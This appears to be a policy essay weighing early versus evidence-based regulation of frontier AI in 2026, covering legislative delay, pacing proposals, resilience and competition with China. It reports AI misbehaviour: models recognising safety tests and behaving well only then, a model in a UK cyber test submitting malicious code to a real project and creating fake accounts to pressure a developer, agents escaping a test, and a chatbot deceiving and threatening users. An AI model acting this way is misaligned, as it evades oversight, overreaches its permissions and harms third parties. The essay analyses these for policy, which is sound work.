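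Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognize the test and behave well. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, that a dangerous model misbehaves in 90% of tests it doesn't recognize, and that a safe model always passes. If the model never recognizes the test, a pass cuts the chance that it is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If a dangerous model recognizes the test 80% of the time and then behaves well, it passes 82% of the time, and a pass cuts the chance only to about 8%. A failure would still be equally strong evidence of danger, but a government that treats an absence of failures as a reason to wait may have little evidence that models are safe.

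In one test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and the usual safeguards against hacking were turned off. In nine of 43 runs, it took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer.

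Newer Claude models attacked less often in the institute's scenario but said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks. The answer matters for policy because better training would be a reason to trust the newer models, while awareness would mean the test no longer works.

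Researchers have some ways around this problem, such as looking inside a model for signs that it suspects a test, changing that belief directly, as Anthropic did, or monitoring what models do in ordinary use, where the work is real. These methods require access that usually only the developer has. METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, shows that companies will sometimes give outsiders more than a published report, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its assessment of the AI agents they use internally. But they took part voluntarily, and companies have less reason to volunteer the more worrying their models are.

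## What is the case for acting before the evidence is in?

People who want early action argue that proof of danger may come too late. AI companies hold most of the evidence, laws take years to pass, and some of the possible harms would be permanent. These are strong arguments for forcing companies to disclose more and for preparing ways to slow AI down. The case for actually slowing it is less certain, because it depends on how long rivals would need to catch up and whether people would use the extra time well.

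### The evidence dilemma

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that more than 100 experts helped to produce, says that governments face an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may lock in rules that do nothing or cause harm, but if it waits for conclusive evidence, it may leave people exposed to serious harm. The survey makes no policy recommendations.

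Evidence is slow to appear partly because the science is immature, and waiting may help with that. Waiting helps less with the other causes Bengio and colleagues describe. Companies keep much of what they know private, and a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor.

The survey also shows how quickly evidence goes out of date. It came out in February 2026 and covers research published before December 2025. According to the survey, AI agents could reliably complete programming tasks about half an hour long. In April, METR measured just over three hours at 80% reliability. If the two standards are similar, the survey's figure was too low by a factor of six within about two months.

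Several AI companies faced the same dilemma in 2025, when they could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They also had no proof that the models would, and they released them with extra safeguards.

### Who produces the evidence?

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that much of the evidence governments are waiting for would have to come from the companies they might regulate. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft announced Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes deceived and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes. A report would have helped other researchers but brought Microsoft bad publicity.

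Lawsuits give companies another reason to keep quiet. An engineer who emails a supervisor about a dangerous design creates a document that an opposing lawyer can use, so lawyers warn companies about what their staff put in writing. Unless the law requires records, a company may be better off not recording a danger.

Academics can't fully make up for this, because many of them depend on the same companies. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the 20 organizations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cite a study in which a large majority of computer science faculty had at some point worked for or taken money from a big technology company. They point out that a prominent 2024 article calling for evidence-based AI policy did not disclose the business ties of five of its 17 authors. The article later acknowledged that some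 affiliations were missing but did not list them.

Some harms are also much easier to study than others. Researchers can easily catch a model insulting an ethnic group, and companies can train it to stop. The model may still describe members of that group in subtly worse terms, which is harder to detect. Researchers may overlook harms to people unlike themselves, such as discrimination by caste in India. There is also no data on a harm that has never happened. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made engineers more willing to neglect warnings.

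Casper and colleagues conclude that a lack of evidence is a reason to adopt process rules, which govern how developers go about their work with AI. They distinguish these from substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with it. In the food industry, a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule, while a ban on an ingredient is substantive. They grant that uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone a substantive rule. But a process rule is much less of a burden if the danger turns out to be imaginary, and it produces the missing evidence.

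They propose 15 measures of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI and would protect whistleblowers. Developers would register frontier models, commission independent risk assessments, and document their security, their use of computing power and their procedures for shutting a model down. If someone sued a company, the court could compare its records with its competitors', which would put a company with unusually poor precautions at a disadvantage. By February 2025 the European Union had adopted nine of the measures in full, and the US federal government had adopted one by setting up an AI safety institute. Laws in California, New York and Illinois have since added several.

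This is a good argument, but it supports much the same policy as Amodei's. AI safety scientists also want that policy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of points they agree on, says that better reporting by frontier developers would greatly help research. Anyone who wants a cap or a ban needs a further argument.

### Do tobacco and fossil fuels fit?

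Casper and colleagues also compare today's calls for more evidence with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries. They quote an example from each debate. In 1965 a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called climate science too uncertain "to justify drastic action at this time". In 2024 several members of Congress objected to a California AI bill's emphasis on "hypothetical risks". S. J. Green, who once ran research at British American Tobacco, later said that demanding scientific proof was "always a formula for inaction and delay".

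The request for evidence does resemble the tobacco industry's, but this tells us little about the danger of AI, because a company whose product was harmless would ask for evidence too. The tobacco industry was also disputing evidence that existed. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking caused lung cancer, and researchers could compare death rates among smokers and nonsmokers. Nobody has built powerful AI, so nobody can measure the harm it does.

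Tobacco executives denied that their product was dangerous, whereas several leaders of AI companies have publicly warned about theirs. Evidence-based arguments have also sometimes led to action. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he called for rules "rooted in science and fact". A year later he signed SB 53, which requires AI companies to provide some of the evidence such rules need.

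Early research on the ozone layer is a closer match to AI. Scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and their prediction led people to look for it. But they could test the chemistry in a laboratory, and there is no comparably testable theory of how a much more capable AI would behave. The precedents are also a biased sample, since people remember the warnings that came true. They are a good reason to be suspicious when an industry asks for more proof, but a poor basis for estimating how dangerous AI is.

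### How far AI can get while a law passes

If a capability doubles every `D` months and a law takes `L` months to apply, the capability grows by a factor of

`2^(L/D)`

before the law has any effect. New York's RAISE Act gives real dates. Legislators introduced it on March 5, 2025, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, an encyclopedia entry. They passed it in June, the governor signed it on December 19, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The whole process takes about 22 months.

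How much AI's time horizon grows over this period depends on the doubling time used. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about seven months for 2019 to 2025. Metavert reports that METR's fit for models since 2023 is about 129 days, and METR's November update implies 3.6 months.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 129 days | Doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, from signing to taking effect (12 months) | 3 times | 8 times | 11 times |
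| RAISE Act, from introduction to taking effect (22 months) | 9 times | 36 times | 68 times |
| A treaty or new regulator that takes three years | 35 times | 360 times | 1,000 times |

These figures are rough. The 95% confidence interval for the 129-day estimate runs from 104 to 158 days, which means the horizon would grow between 19 and 85 times over the 22 months. But actual progress has been about this fast. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the legislature passed the act, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. By November 2026, recent models could manage tasks about a working week long, more than 17 times as long.

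The formula also shows when a legislature would have to start. Suppose it wants a law in force before AI reaches a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours. If the law takes as long as the RAISE Act and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, legislators have to introduce it when the horizon is about 29 hours. The best models have already passed that point. International rules would take even longer. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contrasts negotiations that take years with AI systems that change monthly or even weekly.

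A late law can still be useful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that whether safeguards fall further behind depends not only on how slow the response is, but also on how large each change in AI is, how much margin of safety there was to begin with, and how well the safeguards work. A law that takes two years to make companies store their models securely will still help if the same security works for much more capable models. Delay does the most damage to rules with a fixed technical limit, because legislators have to choose the limit long before it applies.

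Some of the delay is also political. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that amendments made after the act was signed cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and put off enforcement until January 2027. A legislature could avoid much of the delay by giving an agency the power to act now and letting it set the limits later. The timing argument is therefore a stronger reason for governments to prepare early than to restrict AI early.

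### Harm that nobody can undo

Governments usually learn to regulate a technology from its accidents. A plane crashes, investigators find the cause, and regulators make airlines fix it. This works because the harm is visible and limited, and because people can correct the mistake afterward.

Advanced AI might not meet those conditions. In the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo worries about failures that become obvious only after it is too late. A capable model with the wrong goals might realize that its developers would change it if they knew, and behave well until they no longer could. Years of good behavior would then be weak evidence that it was safe. Publishing a model's weights is a simpler example, because the company cannot recall them and anyone with a copy can remove the safeguards.

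If a harm is permanent, a government can't wait to see it and then respond, but that doesn't settle how much to spend on preventing it. Almost any technology could cause a permanent disaster, so the case for acting early also needs some reason to think that AI is likely enough to cause one to matter. A mistaken precaution can also do lasting damage, for instance if it delays a medicine and people die in the meantime. However a government weighs these harms, the possibility of concealed failures is a good reason not to be reassured by a lack of accidents.

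### Building the means to slow down

The mildest kind of early action is to prepare to slow AI down without doing so yet. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about the possibility that automated research will make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, or deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. The signers included Amodei, who later published his own pacing proposals, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

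The employees said they were asking the government because each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. A company that paused for six months might lose its customers without making the world any safer, because its competitors would carry on. The signers therefore have an interest in a rule that binds everyone, even if none of them would act alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, cautioned that pacing AI development will work only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

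Some people who doubt that automation will speed up AI research dramatically still want to prepare for it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues found support for rapid progress toward fully automated research but were less sure how much it would accelerate AI. Their organization, the Institute for Progress, nevertheless recommends that the United States use its talks with China to develop joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify an agreement. The United States would lose little by taking these steps if rapid acceleration never came, and developing them from scratch would take years if it did.

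### Limits on computing power and speed

A week after the employees' statement, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four ways to put that statement into practice within the United States. The project's forecasters call these options tentative.

| Option | What companies would have to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their computing power to serve customers | They could save up data for later training |
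| Minimum shares of computing power | Use perhaps 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | It gains most of its time early, when time is worth less |
| Older models for research | Use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Someone has to judge what counts as AI research |
| Limit on risk | Keep the estimated risk of catastrophe below a set level | The estimates are subjective, and companies would try to influence them |

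Companies might evade a requirement to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more capable. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish this work, so that competitors could read any research a company did to improve its own models. Embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access, would check how companies used the rest of their computing power.

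The rule about older models has the advantage of restricting research more when progress is faster. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a company whose newest model can manage 40-hour tasks would have to do its research with one that can manage tasks of about seven hours. If they double every seven months, the older model could manage tasks of about 16 hours. People who don't expect rapid self-improvement have less reason to oppose the rule, since on their view it would change little.

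A limit on risk targets what people care about and, unlike a cap on computing power, would reward a company for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But the group's own example is alarming. The group supposes that racing ahead carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover and that regulation could cut this to 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three companies, the limit would allow each a risk of about 1% a month, which would bring the combined risk to 40% in about 17 months. By comparison, the US aviation regulator allows a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A legislature that believed the group's figures would probably want something much stricter than this limit.

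The forecasters agree that strict limits should begin by roughly the time an automated coder arrives, for which their median dates range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits should begin today, but all of them want to try a moderate version now, such as reserving 5% to 20% of computing power for safety research.

#### Plan A

AI Futures Project's larger proposal, *AI 2040*, describes a future in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this plan but gives something like it only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists some of the obstacles, including a gridlocked Congress and tension with China.

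*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten post by a contributor to the plan, explains how it would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, find nearly all the existing ones, and move them to data centers that both sides could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop at AI about as good as the best human experts and use it to work out how to make more capable AI safe.

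Companies would have to publish their research methods, which would help others find dangerous practices. Several companies in several countries would reach the frontier together. If the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the computing power the other had added since the deal began, perhaps through remote switches or by attacking data centers built in third countries.

The plan deliberately doesn't go as slowly as possible, because treaties break down, hidden projects have time to advance, and better chips eventually make dangerous training runs small enough to hide. A long delay also leaves people exposed to nuclear war and pandemics that advanced AI might help prevent. *AI 2040*, a critical response, faults the plan for explaining in detail how each country would monitor and threaten the other's computing power, but not how they would make decisions together. This matters because both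 countries would have to agree on what is safe each time they raised the ceiling.

### A halt or a ban

Some people want to stop frontier AI altogether. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter in which it asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It wanted governments to force the laboratories to stop if they refused, but the leading companies carried on.

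The institute's October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The proposal is narrower in that it covers only AI far beyond today's models, but it goes further by setting no end date and putting the burden of proof on developers. Under a cap, by contrast, AI keeps advancing unless a regulator finds a problem.

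The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, favors an international halt to frontier AI. It wants governments to first build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI everywhere. The employees' statement requests something close to this first step but does not call for a halt, so people who disagree about whether to stop AI can still agree to build the means to restrict it.

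### What would the extra time be for?

A pause in 2023 would have given researchers little to study. Models that recognize tests or break into other organizations' computers appeared later, and six months of experiments on GPT-4 would probably have taught researchers little about them. The letter also called for shared safety rules and stronger regulation, which people could have worked on without better models. But a pause would not have made legislators use the time to regulate, and California's law took effect almost three years after the letter.

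Supporters of pacing have partly accepted this point. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in the process, when the danger is greater and AI can do much of the safety research itself. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would almost certainly not be enough to make superintelligence safe. He doubts that human researchers could do it in ten years, but thinks that a huge number of trustworthy, expert-level AIs might do it in a few years.

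Waiting for the best moment to act has its own risk. By the time everyone agrees that AI can automate coding, AI may be able to do something more dangerous, or the government may have changed its mind. Small early trials are a reasonable response because they build experience without taking much time.

A slowdown that collapses could be worse than no slowdown. Companies would keep buying chips while it lasted, so a renewed race might begin with 10 or even 100 times as much computing power. Plan A therefore includes a way to destroy new data centers. Companies would accumulate far fewer extra chips during a six-month pause, but it would also gain far less time.

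Early action could also provoke a political backlash. If the government slows AI and no danger appears, voters may decide that the warnings were false and ignore the next one. A successful policy would look the same as a false alarm, since no disaster occurs in either case. This objection is serious for a long halt but weaker for disclosure rules. Even modest rules meet opposition, though, as the tenfold cut in the RAISE Act's fines shows.

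### Rivals and hidden chips

In January 2026 Amodei argued that if companies in democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. It estimates that if the United States stopped, China would need about a year to catch up, because much of China's progress comes from training on American models' outputs and using American algorithms. If only the United States slowed down, it could therefore gain about a year at most.

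That one-year figure is the weakest in the argument. If Chinese companies could replace American ideas with their own, they might catch up in little more than four to eight months. But racing may not protect the lead either. American companies can't yet keep a determined government from stealing their models, so China might have a superhuman model soon after the first American company did. A year spent improving security could give the United States a longer lead in superhuman models than racing would.

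A slowdown lasting many years would need an agreement under which each side could catch the other cheating. This seems more feasible for AI than one might expect, because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centers. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center. The technology would take a year or two to develop, which is another reason to start developing it before anyone needs it.

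Astral Codex Ten reports that the two countries could find an estimated 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. The time estimate depends on how fast algorithms improve. If a hidden project tripled its software's efficiency every year, then in less than four years its 1.5% of the chips would do as much as the country's whole original stock. Plan A tries to slow algorithms as well as chips, but readers who commented on it doubted that this would be enough. One wanted to restrict what researchers can publish, whereas the plan calls for openness. Kokotajlo replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

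### Who would hold the power?

A government that can slow AI companies down can also favor some of them. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its limit on risk could be abused this way, since an official could pressure assessors to find that a disliked company was too dangerous. A cap on computing power would be harder to abuse because it applies equally to every company and evaluators can measure computing power. The limit on risk fits the danger best, but it also requires the most trust in the government.

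Supporters answer that a race concentrates power too. Kokotajlo fears that one to three companies could end up doing most of the world's work with AI whose values they chose in private. Plan A is meant to prevent this by letting other companies catch up, and each country would regulate its own companies while the others watched. But the plan would also give the US and Chinese governments the ability to destroy much of the world's newer computing power, and they would be better placed than anyone else to run a secret AI project.

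## What is the case against special rules for advanced AI?

Some people think governments should write few or no rules specifically for advanced AI, and should instead enforce existing laws and strengthen society's general defenses. Their arguments are strongest against licensing, bans on publishing models and long pauses. The arguments are weaker against disclosure laws like California's, partly because critics have offered little evidence of what those laws cost.

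### Proof of added risk

Martin Casado, who invests in AI infrastructure for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants regulators to focus on marginal risk. The term usually means the danger AI adds to what people could already do, but Casado (2024), in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst*, defines it more strictly as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental change in policy. Until researchers understand what AI adds, he would keep AI under the same rules as other computer systems.

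He compares AI regulation to policy for the early internet. Worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to another, were a new kind of threat and justified new policies. Governments also tried to put backdoors in encryption, but he says those attempts failed every time and may even have weakened security. He expects AI rules to fail in the same way if nobody has identified what is new about the danger.

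Casado also points to false alarms. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but companies have since run far more powerful models for years with little effect on security. Others warned that faked videos would skew the 2024 US presidential election, and he knew of no meaningful case. These are fair examples, but they involve systems much weaker than today's, so they provide little evidence about a model that can do a week's work. The agents that broke out of an OpenAI test in July 2026 come closer to meeting his standard because, like a worm, they reached computers that nobody had meant them to attack.

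Casado's standard also requires someone to gather the proof. AI companies hold most of the relevant evidence, so a government that adopted the standard would have to pay for its own tests or require companies to share their results, and that requirement would itself be a special rule for AI.

The answer also depends on what a new model is compared with. Suppose each new model raises the share of novices who can complete a dangerous laboratory procedure by three percentage points over the previous model. Each increase is small, but after ten models the share has risen by 30 points. Casado's comparison with ordinary computer systems avoids this problem, provided regulators don't start counting earlier AI models as ordinary computer systems.

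### Relying on existing law

*How Should AI Be Regulated?*, by the firm a16z, says that criminal, civil rights, consumer protection and antitrust laws should still apply when someone uses AI to break them, and that agencies should have the resources to enforce them. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar and still a leading adviser, prefers product liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts this with government approval of models and notes that Europe's strict liability rules start on December 9.

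An advantage of liability is that regulators don't have to predict what will go wrong. The company, which knows its product best, has a financial reason to find out. But this reason is too weak when the harm could exceed everything the company owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion takes a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $500 million.

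### Can probabilities of catastrophe guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and the internet, object to basing policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that these estimates have no sound basis. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but nothing in the past resembles extinction caused by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a huge asteroid impact from the frequency of smaller impacts and the physics of a collision, but there is no comparable theory for AI. Forecasters therefore rely on their own judgments, which vary enormously.

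Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament disagreed widely about the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. The median AI expert put it at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good track record would not show whether a forecaster's estimates of rare risks are accurate. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet their forecasts would differ only for events with a probability below 1%, and their average scores would differ by about 0.0001 on a standard logarithmic scale. Because scores on single questions vary by about 0.3, it would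 take around a hundred million forecasts to tell which forecaster was better.

That figure, however, is for a test in which the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a chance below 1%, about a thousand questions would usually be enough. That is still a lot, and skill at predicting other rare events might not carry over to AI.

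Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a government should not restrict people's freedom because of a contested belief that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their estimates of the risk. Policymakers can also misread these estimates. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

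Their case works only if the estimates are nearly worthless, not merely too high. Even the superforecasters' median of 0.38%, multiplied by eight billion people, comes to about 30 million expected deaths. A government that believed this figure would spend heavily on prevention.

Aryeh Englander, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's blog AI Snake Oil (since renamed), replied that uncertainty also applies to their own argument. They say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they have no better basis for that claim than other people have for their probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but that analysts have other ways to describe uncertainty. One can therefore reject the numbers and still take the danger seriously. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would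 do some good whether the risk is large or negligible.

### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor favor a policy of resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. The policy includes protecting democratic institutions, building the technical and legal capacity for defense, and taking steps that would help however AI develops. It also includes measures that assume people stay in control of AI.

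The internet is again the main precedent. Companies responded to worms by paying people who reported security flaws, testing software automatically and distributing fixes faster, and governments did not restrict computers. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have long found flaws at a scale no human could match. These tools were available to attackers, but defenders used them too and had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan now want schools, hospitals and power grids to get similar help from AI.

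Opponents of special rules would guard against biological weapons by tracking access to dangerous materials and having makers of synthetic DNA screen orders more carefully. An attacker who learned a method from AI would still need the ingredients, equipment and practical skill. These controls would also work against someone who learned the method from a textbook.

They contrast resilience with nonproliferation, which means trying to keep most people from getting dangerous AI. Nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even with enriched uranium to control. They argue that AI has nothing equivalent to control, because its basic techniques are widely known and freely downloadable models are only months behind the best private ones. A government that relied on restricting access would need ever stronger powers, and the restrictions could still fail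 if someone found a cheaper way to train models.

This argument is stronger evidence that resilience is necessary than that it is sufficient. Even if restrictions gain only a few months, hospitals may need those months to secure their computers. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that limiting access might help for a while. They also accept that teenagers could bring down major websites for a time in the early days of the internet, and that the AI transition won't be smooth by default.

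Resilience also requires a government that can pass laws, fund them and coordinate many agencies. The pair admit that the US government is not well known for this and has a poor record on resilience. Like a law, a program that needs years of public spending can come too late.

People disagree more deeply about AI that escapes human control. Better DNA screening would limit one thing such an AI could do, but preparing defenses is hard when the system is better than the defenders at finding weaknesses. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that a profound jump in AI capabilities could come within two to ten years. People who expect such a jump have much less reason to rely on resilience.

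### What do rules cost?

Critics of special rules say the costs fall hardest on small companies. A compliance team that costs $2 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a startup earning $10 million, but less than 0.4% of the revenue of a company above the $500 million threshold, which the state laws set to prevent this problem.

*How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) reports that startups dispute whether such thresholds spare them, but gives no figures. The startups might be right, since a startup may need a lawyer to confirm that it is exempt, or a larger company may pass requirements on to it in a contract. Frazier's clearest example of a badly designed rule comes from bills in Utah and Washington that would make AI companion apps remind users, as often as every hour, that they are using AI. Those bills could burden small companies, but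 they are not rules for frontier models.

The number of bills is a more plausible source of cost. According to a16z's *The Evidence Gap*, legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills across the 50 states in 2025. Most bills never become law, but a small company with customers in every state may have to follow all the ones that do. The firm asks policymakers to build a better record of the burdens and benefits of state AI laws, so that courts can weigh them. The request is sensible and suggests that even opponents consider the present evidence thin. Frazier wants laws to require data collection on their effects and to expire unless legislators renew them, which would help provide the missing evidence.

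Rules can also delay benefits. If a new medicine would save 10,000 lives a year, a six-month delay means 5,000 more deaths. Casado points to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers and computers that diagnose better than doctors, and concludes that the best policy might be to invest aggressively in AI. However, a limit on the largest language models would have little effect on self-driving cars, and it would delay a medicine only if the medicine was waiting on the model. If promising drugs are already waiting for clinical trials, discovering another one six months later may not delay when it reaches patients. Narayanan and Kapoor's own argument that AI spreads slowly therefore makes a short delay to new models look less harmful.

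Having no standing rules can cause problems too, because a government can still intervene without a law written for AI, and companies may then have less idea what to expect. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), citing Politico, reports that in June 2026 AI executives who had supported Trump's deregulation complained that his improvised controls were worse than anything President Biden had proposed.

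### Are AI companies seeking protection?

In the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), regulatory adviser Eric Miller accuses Amodei of attempting regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to protect itself from competitors. Amodei had proposed in June that the government be allowed to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller argues that only rich companies could afford the tests and that restrictions on open models, which anyone can download, would push customers toward companies like Anthropic. He compares this to letting brand-name drug makers design the approval process for generic drugs.

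The strength of this argument depends on the rule. A disclosure law that covers Anthropic and exempts small companies gives Anthropic little protection from competition. A ban on open models could remove some of its cheapest competitors, so anyone who proposes one should have to show that a less restrictive rule wouldn't work. Miller doesn't estimate what testing would cost or how many companies it would exclude.

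Anthropic's rivals support some of the same proposals. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis had each published a plan calling for independent testing and a US-led body, though they disagreed about the government's role. Their agreement doesn't refute the charge, because established companies could all gain from keeping newcomers out. They might also gain from a slower race. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions to build the biggest model may not be the best way to attract customers.

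Opponents of regulation also have financial interests. Casado's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, makes money from companies that state AI laws might burden. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, Johnston (2026), writing for a group critical of the firm, says it helped launch a $100 million political fund and successfully pushed for an executive order against those laws.

A company that wanted protection would warn that advanced AI is dangerous whether or not it was, so its warning is weak evidence, but it could still be true. The practical answer is to have someone else check the claim and write the rule. Noah (2026) takes this position in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, opposing rules made by Anthropic and OpenAI but also calling Trump a fool for saying that no regulation is needed.

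### Competition with China

US officials' main argument against slowing down is that China would catch up. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead, that he wanted to keep it that way, and that "whoever wins AI, wins". According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’...* (2026), he treated this as non-negotiable. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global efforts to govern AI.

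Amodei agrees with Trump that a Chinese lead would be dangerous, but thinks the two countries might be able to slow down together. John Strand, who owns a security company, told TechRadar that until both governments and the leading laboratories negotiate, restrictions by one country or company would be hard to sustain. He compared this to the nuclear arms race, in which the danger eventually made rivals discuss limits.

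Competition with China is a poor argument against disclosure or resilience. Writing a safety report uses almost no computing power, and better security would make it harder for China to steal American models. Opponents of special rules also disagree about restricting chip exports. Casado thinks the restrictions have probably helped the United States a little, but Miller says they led Beijing to spend billions of dollars on a competing chip industry.

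### Who changed their minds in autumn 2026?

The year's incidents and a wave of public warnings in September did not persuade Sacks. He said fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). He told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, without asking for anything in return. This would test their sincerity, but it ignores the competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026) considers anxiety about AI rational but calls September's discussion "absurd and irresponsible".

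Others became more open to slowing down. Altman and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call in September. In *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, Rao (2026) argued that people who want fast progress should support pacing too, because steadier development would be faster in the end.

Narayanan's position partly shifted. In July, he said in *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) that his view of AI as a normal technology was correct unless something like recursive self-improvement caused a sudden break. In September, he called a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without human oversight, "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing power. He still doubted that Anthropic's figures on automated research meant such a loop was near. But a rule against it would be a special rule for advanced AI, and a government would have to adopt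 it before the harm occurred.

His main proposal did not change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that resilience is the most neglected defense and must become central. They accepted that slowing down can buy valuable time. They also reported that expert reviewers had rejected research papers written by AI agents, which they took as evidence that AI could not yet do open-ended research.

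Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, still preferred existing laws for each industry, and doubted that anyone could enforce a ban on self-improvement without a clear definition. He asked whether such a ban would cover a coding agent that improves the software used to train a model. Under Narayanan's version, a regulator might answer this by asking whether people still review and approve the important steps. The regulator would then have to decide which steps are important, and make sure the people approving them understand what the AI has done. Lorica thought it more practical to require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one, though he wasn't sure who should set the standard.

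## Did the evidence come in time in 2026?

In 2026, evidence that frontier models could be dangerous appeared before the models had caused a catastrophe, as people who favor waiting had hoped. But by December 5, the evidence had not led to any binding federal rule for frontier developers in general. The government had briefly forced one company to withdraw its models, the largest companies had made voluntary promises, and Congress had passed none of the three strong bills its members had written. People disagree about whether this means that waiting for evidence works, that it is too slow, or that it lets companies write their own rules.

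### Mythos Preview and the call for testing

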